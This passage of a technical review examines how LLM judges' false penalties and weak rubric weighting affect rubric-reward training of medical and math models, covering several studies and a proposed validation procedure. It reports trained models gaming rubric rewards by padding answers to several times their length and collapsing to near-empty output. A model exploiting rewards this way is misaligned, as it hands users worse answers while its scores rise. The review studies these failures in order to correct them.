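The strong judge's rate of wrong credits was fairly low, but the medical model trained with it still got worse in important ways. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when comparing answers with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when comparing them without it.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The average length of its answers nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The next table shows how often the answers satisfied each kind of rubric item.

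| What the item checks | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of something wanted | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| *of which general accuracy* | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| *of which specific prohibitions* | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

This outcome is unsurprising given the weights. On a 100-point scale, the trained model gained about 13.4 points on presence items and lost about 0.2 on absence items. Even if it had failed every absence item, it would have lost only 4.4 points and still finished 9 points ahead.

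The 78.4% figure depends partly on the researchers' prompt, which had the panel rate conciseness and relevance separately and said that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the untrained model's style. No physicians compared the answers.

The decline was smaller on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. However, the same RubricHub-trained model wrote both sets of answers, and the panel rated them without seeing any rubric, so HealthBench's penalties can't have caused the smaller decline. A more likely reason is that the answers to those questions grew only 1.7 times longer.

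The study therefore shows what happened when faults had little weight, but not whether adding penalties would have prevented the decline. The researchers leave that test to future work. Penalties might be hard to apply, because padding and irrelevance were among the faults that grew most, and they seem to be the hardest for judges to assess. Dropping negative criteria, as Li and colleagues did, avoids false penalties but leaves those faults almost unpenalized.

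### Training with twelve imperfect judges

Plesner and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, and their rubrics do include penalty items. They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on PRBench's legal and financial questions, using 12 judges. The runs differ in the mistakes each judge naturally makes, with no errors added deliberately.

The grading prompt shows the judge each item's weight and includes the usual warning about negative criteria. The HealthBench runs use the benchmark's original scoring formula as the reward, so a false penalty subtracts points.

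Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 supplied the reference verdicts and graded the trained models. The table gives results for six of the judges on HealthBench's hard questions. "Agreement" is the average share of verdicts on which a judge matched the three reference models.

| Training judge | Agreement | Qwen3 8B's score | Qwen3 1.7B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
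| gpt-oss-20b | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| *No training* | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Qwen3 Next 80B disagreed with the reference models on about a third of verdicts, yet it trained the 8B model as well as gpt-oss-20b did. Across all three subjects, two cheap judges that the researchers picked after seeing the results produced 8B models that averaged 1 to 3 points (out of 100) below the best available. The reference models agree with each other on only 84–91% of verdicts, so Gemma 4 31B's 85% agreement with them is about as high as one could expect.

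The judges must have made some errors on penalty items, but the paper doesn't separate these from errors on required items. Its closest analysis compares how well different measures of a judge account for the 8B model's scores. The false-positive rate accounts for about 4% of the variation and the false-negative rate for about 1%, while which judge was used accounts for 43%. The false-positive rate counts every wrong "met" verdict, so the 4% combines false credit on required items with false penalties on penalty items.

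### Where the tolerance for errors runs out

The results are much less reassuring for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. It scored 0.29 on a mix of hard and ordinary HealthBench questions before training. Of the eleven judges with results for this model, training with only three raised its score, while one left it unchanged and seven lowered it.

Some runs failed completely. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the 1.7B model's average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. A one-token answer can hardly contain a fault, so false penalties on longer answers may have caused this. But LFM2's verdicts were close to random on required items too, and Plesner and colleagues don't break down the rewards. Models of all three sizes trained with the Qwen3 8B judge ended below their starting scores despite the judge's 77% agreement, and the researchers could not explain why.

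On PRBench, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 with every judge, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end of training, 35% to 96% of answers were cut off, depending on the run. PRBench penalizes tangents and irrelevant content, but these penalties evidently did not keep answers short. The researchers can't tell how much of the extra text was useful.

Plesner and colleagues stopped their HealthBench runs after about 100 steps, which may also have been too early to see the harm from a weak judge. At step 100 of the Scale AI medical runs, which used a similar number of questions per step, the model trained with the weak judge scored 0.255 on HealthBench and the one trained with the strong judge scored 0.266. By step 450, the gap had grown from 0.011 to 0.039. In both projects, a mediocre judge produced real gains early on, and the comparison suggests that their results conflict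 less than their titles do. It is a rough comparison because the projects used different models and rubrics.

Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test longer training, run controlled repeats, or look specifically for weaknesses that a model could exploit. Their results support using a cheap judge for a short training run with an 8B model, but they don't show that false penalties are harmless.

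### Training on pitfalls alone

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test more directly what penalties contribute. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using rubrics with three kinds of item. "Suggest" items reward the expected steps, "bonus" items reward especially good ideas, and "pitfall" items penalize specific mistakes. On average, a problem has 4.6 suggest items, 1.3 pitfall items and 0.7 bonus items.

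The pitfalls are true penalty items, since the judge marks one as satisfied when the solution contains the mistake. One pitfall penalizes expanding a product incorrectly and losing a "+2". GPT-5 wrote the rubrics after comparing its own correct and flawed solutions, so it didn't have to predict every mistake.

The judge, gpt-oss-20b, also identifies the step in which each mistake occurs, and training applies the penalty only to that step. For comparison, Xie and colleagues also trained a model with the same rubrics but the usual single reward for the whole solution. In both versions, the model also receives a reward for a correct final answer. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

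| Rubric items used | One reward per solution | Separate reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest only | 68.53 | 71.39 |
| Pitfall only | 67.69 | 71.97 |
| Bonus only | 68.00 | 70.89 |
| All three | 68.96 | 72.53 |

With step-level rewards, pitfalls alone did nearly as well as the full rubric and slightly better than either kind of positive item. But these differences are small, and the paper reports only one score for each combination. The gap between the two columns is larger and appears in every row.

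Pitfalls were the least useful items when the whole solution got a single reward. They raised accuracy by 0.43 points over DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used no rubric and scored 67.26. The gain was probably small because the penalties mostly repeated the information in the final-answer reward. In a sample of 100 solutions, the judge reported 24.2% of the listed pitfalls in incorrect solutions and 2.5% in correct ones. Knowing which step went wrong adds information that a wrong final answer doesn't provide.

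The 2.5% also means that the judge's false-penalty rate on correct solutions was low, even if every one of those reports was wrong. However, the sample has only about 126 pitfall verdicts, and it doesn't show how many penalties on incorrect solutions were justified. Two of the researchers agreed with the judge on 89.3% of 664 items, but that figure combines all item types.

### How step-level rewards contain a false penalty

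In ordinary GRPO, a false penalty counts against the whole answer. Step-level rewards confine the penalty to one step but don't weaken it there. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the judge gives a pitfall verdict on step 2 of each, wrongly penalizing one. After normalization, step 2 of that solution gets −2.65, the same value a lone penalty would give a whole answer in ordinary GRPO.

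If half of the eight solutions reach the right answer, each correct one also gets about +1 for its final answer. A wrongly penalized step in a correct solution therefore ends up at about −1.65, so training discourages it even though it was a good step. The other steps keep their +1 and are still reinforced, provided the rubric rewards don't affect them.

The method also ignores any step that has a verdict in only one of the eight solutions, because there is nothing to compare it with. This would remove some false penalties, but also some correct ones.

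These results may not carry over to advice or legal analysis. Mathematics solutions have numbered steps, a final answer that software can check, and mistakes that a rubric can describe precisely. "Contains irrelevant content" has none of these advantages, and if the irrelevance lies in the answer's overall balance, there may be no single passage to penalize. (Even in mathematics, the judge and the two researchers agreed on which step an item belonged to only 80.7% of the time.)

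### Reversing the sign of every item

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HealthBench conversations with rubrics altered in various ways, to test what happens when training rewards the wrong behavior. HealthBench rubrics include penalty items. In the most extreme version, they reversed the sign of every weight, so the model lost points for required content and gained points for faults.

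They ran each test with ordinary rubric rewards and with their own "scaffolded" method, which shows the model part of the rubric early in training, then gradually removes it. The table gives scores on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations graded with the original rubrics. The untrained model scored 23.4.

| Rubric used in training | Ordinary rubric rewards | Scaffolded training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 56.4 |
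| Contradictory items added | 46.8 | 49.3 |
| Vague items added | 43.7 | 49.8 |
| Half of the items removed | 43.2 | 48.1 |
| Every sign reversed | 4.3 | 8.2 |

(Gupta and Joshi's figure of a fall from 23.4 to 2.9 appears to come from an earlier version of this test.)

Vague, contradictory or missing rubric items reduced the benefit of training, but the model still scored much higher than before training. Reversing the signs left the model much worse than it was without training, as Rad and colleagues' analysis would predict.

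The test provides little evidence about penalties in particular, because Zhou and colleagues also reversed the required items, which carry most of the weight. The final score of 4.3 suggests that the model mainly learned to leave out wanted content, since a blank answer scores 0 on HealthBench and a model that had also learned to commit the listed faults would probably have scored lower. The model hadn't lost much medical knowledge, since its accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, fell only from 61.8% before training to 61.2% after.

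Reversing only the penalty items would better simulate a judge that returns the wrong flag on negative criteria. The damage would probably be smaller, but it might be more dangerous, because the model could learn to commit faults while still improving on required content, and its total score might then rise.

Zhou and colleagues also compared five judges, using scaffolded training and the original rubrics. Two of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human experts equally well, with a kappa of 0.74 on 940 items. The model trained with Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge scored 48.9, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 56.6. The gap could come from chance differences between runs or from differences in which verdicts each judge got wrong. Either way, it supports Plesner and colleagues' finding that a judge's overall agreement does not reliably predict how well it will work for training.

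### An experiment that would isolate false penalties

Li and colleagues' reason for dropping negative criteria is still the closest thing to direct evidence that false penalties harm training, but they don't support it with error rates.

HealthBench would suit a controlled test because its rubrics already contain penalties. Researchers could start with one reliable judge and, in a first training run, have software change a fixed share of its "not met" verdicts on penalty items to "met". A second run would instead withhold the same total number of points on required items, to show whether false penalties do more harm than other wrongly lost points. A third would apply as many false penalties as the first, but only to the longest or most definite answers in each group.

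Comparing the first and third runs would show whether models learn to hedge or shorten their answers when false penalties are tied to a particular style. Each run would need several repeats and probably more than 100 steps. Physicians who had seen neither the rubric nor the judge's verdicts should compare the resulting answers, because a language model grading them might share the training judge's bias against frank advice.

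## Changes that make penalty verdicts more reliable

A developer can change how the judge works, how the penalties are worded, or how the reward uses the verdicts. Most changes to the judging need few resources, but the evidence for them is mixed. The largest measured gain comes from replacing broad penalties with a reward that checks an answer sentence by sentence, which doesn't make the verdicts on broad penalties more accurate.

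### One call per criterion

When a judge grades a whole rubric in one call, its verdict on one item can depend on which other items are included. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and measures it by comparing joint verdicts with verdicts from separate calls. With up to ten HealthBench items per answer, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of items, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Random variation can't explain this, because each model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same task.

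Interference might be worse for penalties. In a joint call, a penalty item appears among required items that a good answer mostly meets, so the judge could keep returning "met" for the penalty too. The study pools penalties with required items, so its results can't confirm this.

Separate calls also aren't always more accurate. The table shows how often each judge's HealthBench verdicts matched those of GPT-4.1, which is itself a judge, not an expert.

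| Judge | Separate calls | One joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |

The two larger models did slightly better when they judged each item in a separate call, and the two smaller ones did better when they judged all the items in one joint call. The paper's remedy is to train the judge to reason about each item in a joint call much as it would if it judged that item alone. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the match between joint and separate verdicts from 81.9% to 87.4%, but lowered the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 from 77.3% to 73.1%.

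Separate calls add substantial overhead in training. A run that samples eight answers to each of 64 prompts for 300 steps has 153,600 answers to grade. With 20 items per rubric, grading each item separately takes about 3.1 million calls, compared with 153,600 if one call grades the whole rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch make separate calls the default in Autorubric, and limit the overhead by running them in parallel and caching the shared part of the prompt.

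A compromise would be to grade the required items together in one call and give each penalty item its own call. If two of the 20 items are penalties, that takes three calls per answer instead of 20, and no required item can influence a penalty verdict. This follows from the interference results, but given the accuracy figures above, it seems worth testing on the chosen judge first.

### Reasons before the verdict

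A language model writes its output in order, so a verdict that it writes first can't draw on the explanation that follows. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes six rounds of work on a judge that rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. The first round used the original prompt. The next four changed the instructions, for example by tightening definitions and capping the score for known defects, but did not improve exact agreement with the reference scores. The last round moved the explanation ahead of the score without changing the rubric, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

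The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The 42.6% comes from the round just before, which was the worst of the six, and the original prompt had scored 46.3%. The judge's exact matches rose from 23 directories to 28, or from 25 if the original prompt is the baseline. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to their scores labeled the other 39. The scores are general quality ratings, so the result doesn't show what would happen with penalty items.

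Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found the opposite on HealthBench. They compared the majority verdict of five judges with physicians' verdicts. The majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.62 with HealthBench's official grader prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, and 0.68 with a prompt that asked only for a score. The comparison was exploratory and the prompts differ in other ways, so asking for an explanation first may not be the cause of the lower score.

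One of Han and Kim's examples uses an absence-based item, which a response meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response consisting entirely of follow-up questions as "met", even though it correctly explained that such a response should fail. Han and Kim say the explanation comes before the verdict, but the verdict comes first in the output they print. The explanation concludes that the criterion is met, "meaning it fails the rubric requirement", which looks like an attempt to justify a verdict already given. GPT-6 Luna made the same error without giving an explanation.

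If the judge already writes an explanation, putting it before the verdict adds no text, so it is worth doing despite the mixed evidence. A second check that compares each explanation with its verdict would also catch reversals like this one, whichever comes first.

### Permission to answer "cannot assess"

Autorubric also lets the judge answer "cannot assess" instead of giving a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch provide four ways to score that answer (SKIP, ZERO, PARTIAL and FAIL), and the choice affects penalties differently from required items.

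Suppose the judge can't decide whether the chatbot's answer about the cold recommends antibiotics. Under HealthBench's formula, the answer scores 5/8 without the penalty and 1/8 with it. Skipping the item gives 5/8, the same as if the judge had cleared the answer, while deducting half the penalty gives 3/8. Under the normalized reward, skipping the item also removes its 4 points from the denominator. The score is again 5/8, but here that lies between the 9/12 for avoiding the fault and the 5/12 for committing it.

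Abstention is appropriate when the judge lacks the information to check for a fault, such as when a response cites a study that the judge can't look up. Human graders need the option too, as Afrasyab's physicians did. In training, however, an abstention that carries no penalty would reward a model for making claims that the judge can't verify. Applying part of the penalty, or passing the item to a judge with search tools, would reduce that incentive.

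The option to abstain helps only if the judge uses it on verdicts it would otherwise get wrong, and a judge will rarely abstain when it is confident in a wrong verdict.

Graded examples can also help an uncertain judge. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on chemistry exam answers, adding five examples raised a judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 verdicts improving and 32 getting worse. Autorubric balances "met" and "not met" examples so that the judge doesn't become biased toward either verdict. Balance should matter even more for penalties, since nearly all randomly chosen examples would show answers without the fault.

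### Failure clauses

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes both the wording of a rubric and how its items combine. Its method, ProRubric, has a language model rewrite a checklist as two to five broader dimensions. Each dimension's description ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole dimension, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per dimension, and the answer earns that dimension's weight only if it satisfies everything in the description and doesn't trigger the failure clause.

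In the cold rubric, one dimension might combine the warning signs with the advice on antibiotics, with a total weight of 5 + 4 = 9. An answer that lists the warning signs but recommends antibiotics gets 5 of 12 points under the normalized reward and none under ProRubric. But if the judge wrongly decides that an answer recommends antibiotics, the answer now loses 9 points instead of 4.

In an experiment on 300 medical answers, the new wording led the judge to penalize at least one kind of fault. The researchers edited each answer to recommend a needless, high-risk medical test, then graded it again. The average reward rose by 0.3 points with the original criteria and fell by 5.8 points with ProRubric. When the original criteria were grouped but not rewritten, it fell by 1.4 points, about as large as the change from a harmless paraphrase.

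Even 5.8 points is a modest drop, because an average dimension is worth 20 to 50 points out of 100. Most answers therefore kept the dimension's points or had already lost them for another reason. The edit also tests only whether the judge notices a fault, not how often the clause causes good answers to fail.

The training results measure the model's answers, not the accuracy of the verdicts. The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. "Appropriateness" is the score on HealthBench's physician-written consensus criteria, which were not used in training, and "coverage" is the score on the benchmark's ordinary rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

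| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 ± 1.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 ± 1.4 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 0.3 |
| Original checklist, one overall score | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 ± 0.1 |

ProRubric recovered about 11 of the 28 points of appropriateness that ordinary rubric training lost. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, but the ranges overlap, so the clauses may have made no difference. The comparison could also understate their effect, because the researchers deleted only sentences with explicit failure wording and left other descriptions of failure in the rubric.

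The result in the last row is harder to attribute to failure clauses. When the judge read the original checklist and gave a single overall rating, the trained model did as well as it did with ProRubric. Most of the gain in medicine therefore seems to come from no longer adding up separate verdicts.

ProRubric needs only one rewrite per prompt, before training starts. However, the rewritten criteria are meant to be descriptions that a judge can apply only by understanding the whole answer. This makes the rubric harder to satisfy with a passing mention, but also harder to check than a specific item like "Recommends antibiotics".

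### Penalties that widen or narrow during training

A penalty gives GRPO no training signal if every answer avoids it or every answer incurs it. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) adjust such penalties during training. For each prompt, the model writes four answers without seeing the rubric and four after seeing it. If all eight avoid the fault, a second model rewrites the penalty to catch subtler violations. If none do, the second model narrows the penalty to clear violations.

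For example, if none of the eight answers recommended antibiotics, the item might become "Recommends antibiotics or suggests asking a doctor for them". If all eight did, it might become "Tells the user to take a named antibiotic". The weight stays the same, and the judge rechecks only the changed items. The next time the prompt comes up, the process starts again from the original wording.

Narrowing a penalty could make verdicts more reliable, because clear violations are easier to recognize. It might even fix a penalty that the judge had been wrongly applying to every answer. Widening a penalty probably makes verdicts less reliable, and it is likely to happen much more often. If 5% of answers have a fault, all eight answers avoid it about 66% of the time, assuming independence. The rewriter then widens the penalty toward borderline cases, where judges and experts are most likely to disagree.

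Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit of rewriting for required and penalty items together. Qwen3-8B trained with ordinary rubric rewards scored 41.9 on HealthBench's hard questions and 49.9 on a Chinese medical benchmark. Adding only the rewriting step raised the first score to 46.3 but lowered the second to 48.7. Removing that step from their full method lowered the HealthBench score from 46.9 to 43.1 and the Chinese benchmark score from 52.8 to 51.0. The rewriting seems useful overall, but it isn't clear whether the penalty items contributed.

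The full method reached the ordinary reward's best HealthBench score in half as many steps, but it used eight answers per prompt at each step instead of four. When both methods used eight, the gap on HealthBench shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4. The rewriting and rechecking also add model calls throughout training.

### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

One way to find ambiguous criteria is to look for disagreement between judges. Han and Kim had five judges apply the parts of each rubric to a development sample. An editor model then rewrote the parts the judges disagreed on most, without access to human labels.

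On news summaries, the edits raised agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.58 to 0.65. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (difference −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of casual dialogues, the edits did not clearly improve either kind of agreement.

As a control, Han and Kim also edited the same number of parts that the procedure had not selected. On the summaries, these edits barely changed agreement between judges, so the procedure was finding real ambiguity. Agreement with people was slightly higher after the control edits on all three datasets, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

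The likely reason is that an editor can settle an ambiguity in a way the experts wouldn't. Suppose judges disagree about whether a paragraph on flu vaccination counts as "irrelevant content" in the answer about the cold. The editor could write that all advice on other illnesses is irrelevant, and every judge would then penalize the paragraph. If physicians consider the paragraph useful, the judges would now agree on a false penalty.

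None of the HealthBench criteria in this study is a penalty item, but the reasoning applies at least as well to broad penalties. Disagreement between judges is still a cheap way to find items that need work. A few expert labels can then decide which reading is right. (Running all six versions of the rubrics took 129,770 judge requests and cost about $237, or less than a fifth of a cent each.)

### FORK: checking each sentence

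A general penalty such as "Contains irrelevant content" requires one verdict on a whole answer. Ryu and colleagues' FORK reward instead evaluates whether each sentence is necessary and correct.

One model splits the answer into roughly sentence-length units, leaving out greetings and headings. The judge then decides which sentences contribute to which rubric items. Each item has one credit, which its matching sentences share equally, so three sentences that repeat the same warning get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. The judge separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct.

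Precision, *P*, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. (Here it describes the answer's content, not the judge's penalties.) FORK combines it with rubric coverage, *R*, which is the weighted share of rubric items that the answer satisfies:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of the two. A larger β gives coverage more influence.

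Suppose the cold rubric uses the absence-based item "Does not recommend antibiotics" (+4). The chatbot's answer covers 9 of 12 points, so *R* is 0.75. Of its three sentences, the one about viruses supports the antibiotics item and the one about when to see a doctor supports the warning-signs item. "This sounds like a common cold" supports neither, so *P* is 2/3 and the reward is 0.71. Adding three sentences about flu vaccination leaves *R* at 0.75 but lowers *P* to 2/6 and the reward to 0.46.

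The example also shows the weakness of judging necessity by the rubric alone, since the user needs to be told that it's probably a cold.

### What FORK changed in training

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions with several rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers, along with coverage, precision and average length in characters.

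| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Larger weights on absence-based items | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general items added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| FORK, simpler necessity check | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0% | 4,312 |
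| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The paper's main result is that FORK had a win rate of 68.0%, compared with 3.1% for ordinary rubric coverage and 10.6% for OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria during training. OnlineRubrics had the highest win rate of the other coverage-based rewards. FORK's higher win rate came with a loss of about three points of coverage.

Raising the weights of absence-based items hardly helped. Precision fell slightly, and the answers were almost as long as before, perhaps because prohibiting a specific error doesn't discourage padding.

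The two general items require every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, yet the win rate was only 4.3%. The simpler version of FORK asks the judge much the same questions about each sentence and reached 44.0%. It also combines the results differently, so sentence-level checking may not account for the whole gain. But a single yes-or-no verdict on a 9,000-character answer is unlikely to change when one tangent among many is removed, so it provides little training signal.

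Sharing credits among sentences also seems to make the necessity verdicts more accurate. When the researchers deleted the sentences this method chose, rubric scores barely fell until 40% of all sentences were gone. When they deleted the simpler check's choices, scores fell from the start. The test somewhat favors the credit method, because the credits and the scores come from the same rubric.

All of these results depend on language-model judges, and no physicians compared the answers. With a different comparison prompt, FORK won 84.8% of the time and the simpler version 84.6%, so the advantage of the credit method may be small. FORK also needs extra model calls for every answer to split it, match sentences to items, set the threshold and check the facts.

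FORK is a better replacement for broad penalties than for penalties for serious errors. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, 15 of them necessary and correct, and covers 75% of the rubric. If one good sentence becomes a dangerous dosing error, the reward falls from 0.75 to about 0.72, the same drop as if it had become a harmless tangent. A rubric still needs heavily weighted items for such errors.

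### A procedure for validating penalty verdicts

Developers cannot tell from these results how accurate a particular judge will be on a particular set of penalties. The following procedure is an inference from the evidence on judges' errors, not a published protocol.

The first step is to label penalties separately from required items. At least two experts should decide whether each answer has the fault, without seeing the judge's verdict and with "can't tell" as an option. The experts' agreement with each other on penalties is a fair benchmark for the judge's results. Items that depend on something being absent from the answer need their own category.

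The second step is to collect enough real faults. The sampling shouldn't depend on the judge's verdicts. Two samples work better than one:

| Sample | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched | Answers from weaker models, difficult prompts, and good answers with a fault inserted | Sensitivity |
| Random | Ordinary answers from the model that the judge will grade | Specificity, and how common the fault is |

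Inserted faults are cheap, but they may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the results should list the two separately.

The third step is to report sensitivity and precision for each type of fault, such as unsafe suggestions, factual errors, irrelevance and overstatement. Precision needs care, because oversampling faults inflates it. Suppose the judge catches 80 of 100 faulty answers and wrongly penalizes 15 of 300 clean ones. In the combined sample, 80 of its 95 penalties are correct, or 84%. If π is the share of ordinary answers with the fault, its precision in normal use is

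$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

At a fault rate of 5%, this gives 46%, the same as in the earlier worked example.

This estimate depends heavily on the number of clean answers. With 300, the 95% interval for the false-penalty rate runs from about 2.5% to 7.5%, which corresponds to a precision between 36% and 63%. With 1,000, the precision range narrows to 40–54%. For sensitivity, 100 faulty answers per type give a margin of about ±8 percentage points.

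Developers who plan to train on the scores should also compare false-penalty rates for short and long answers, and for frank and hedged ones, because a difference in these rates rewards the model for its style. They should repeat the check on answers from partway through training, because the model may by then write in ways the original sample didn't cover.

If the results show that a broad penalty has low precision, the developer can replace it with specific faults or a sentence-level check. If a serious fault has low sensitivity, it is better to start with a stronger judge or a more explicit description of the fault.
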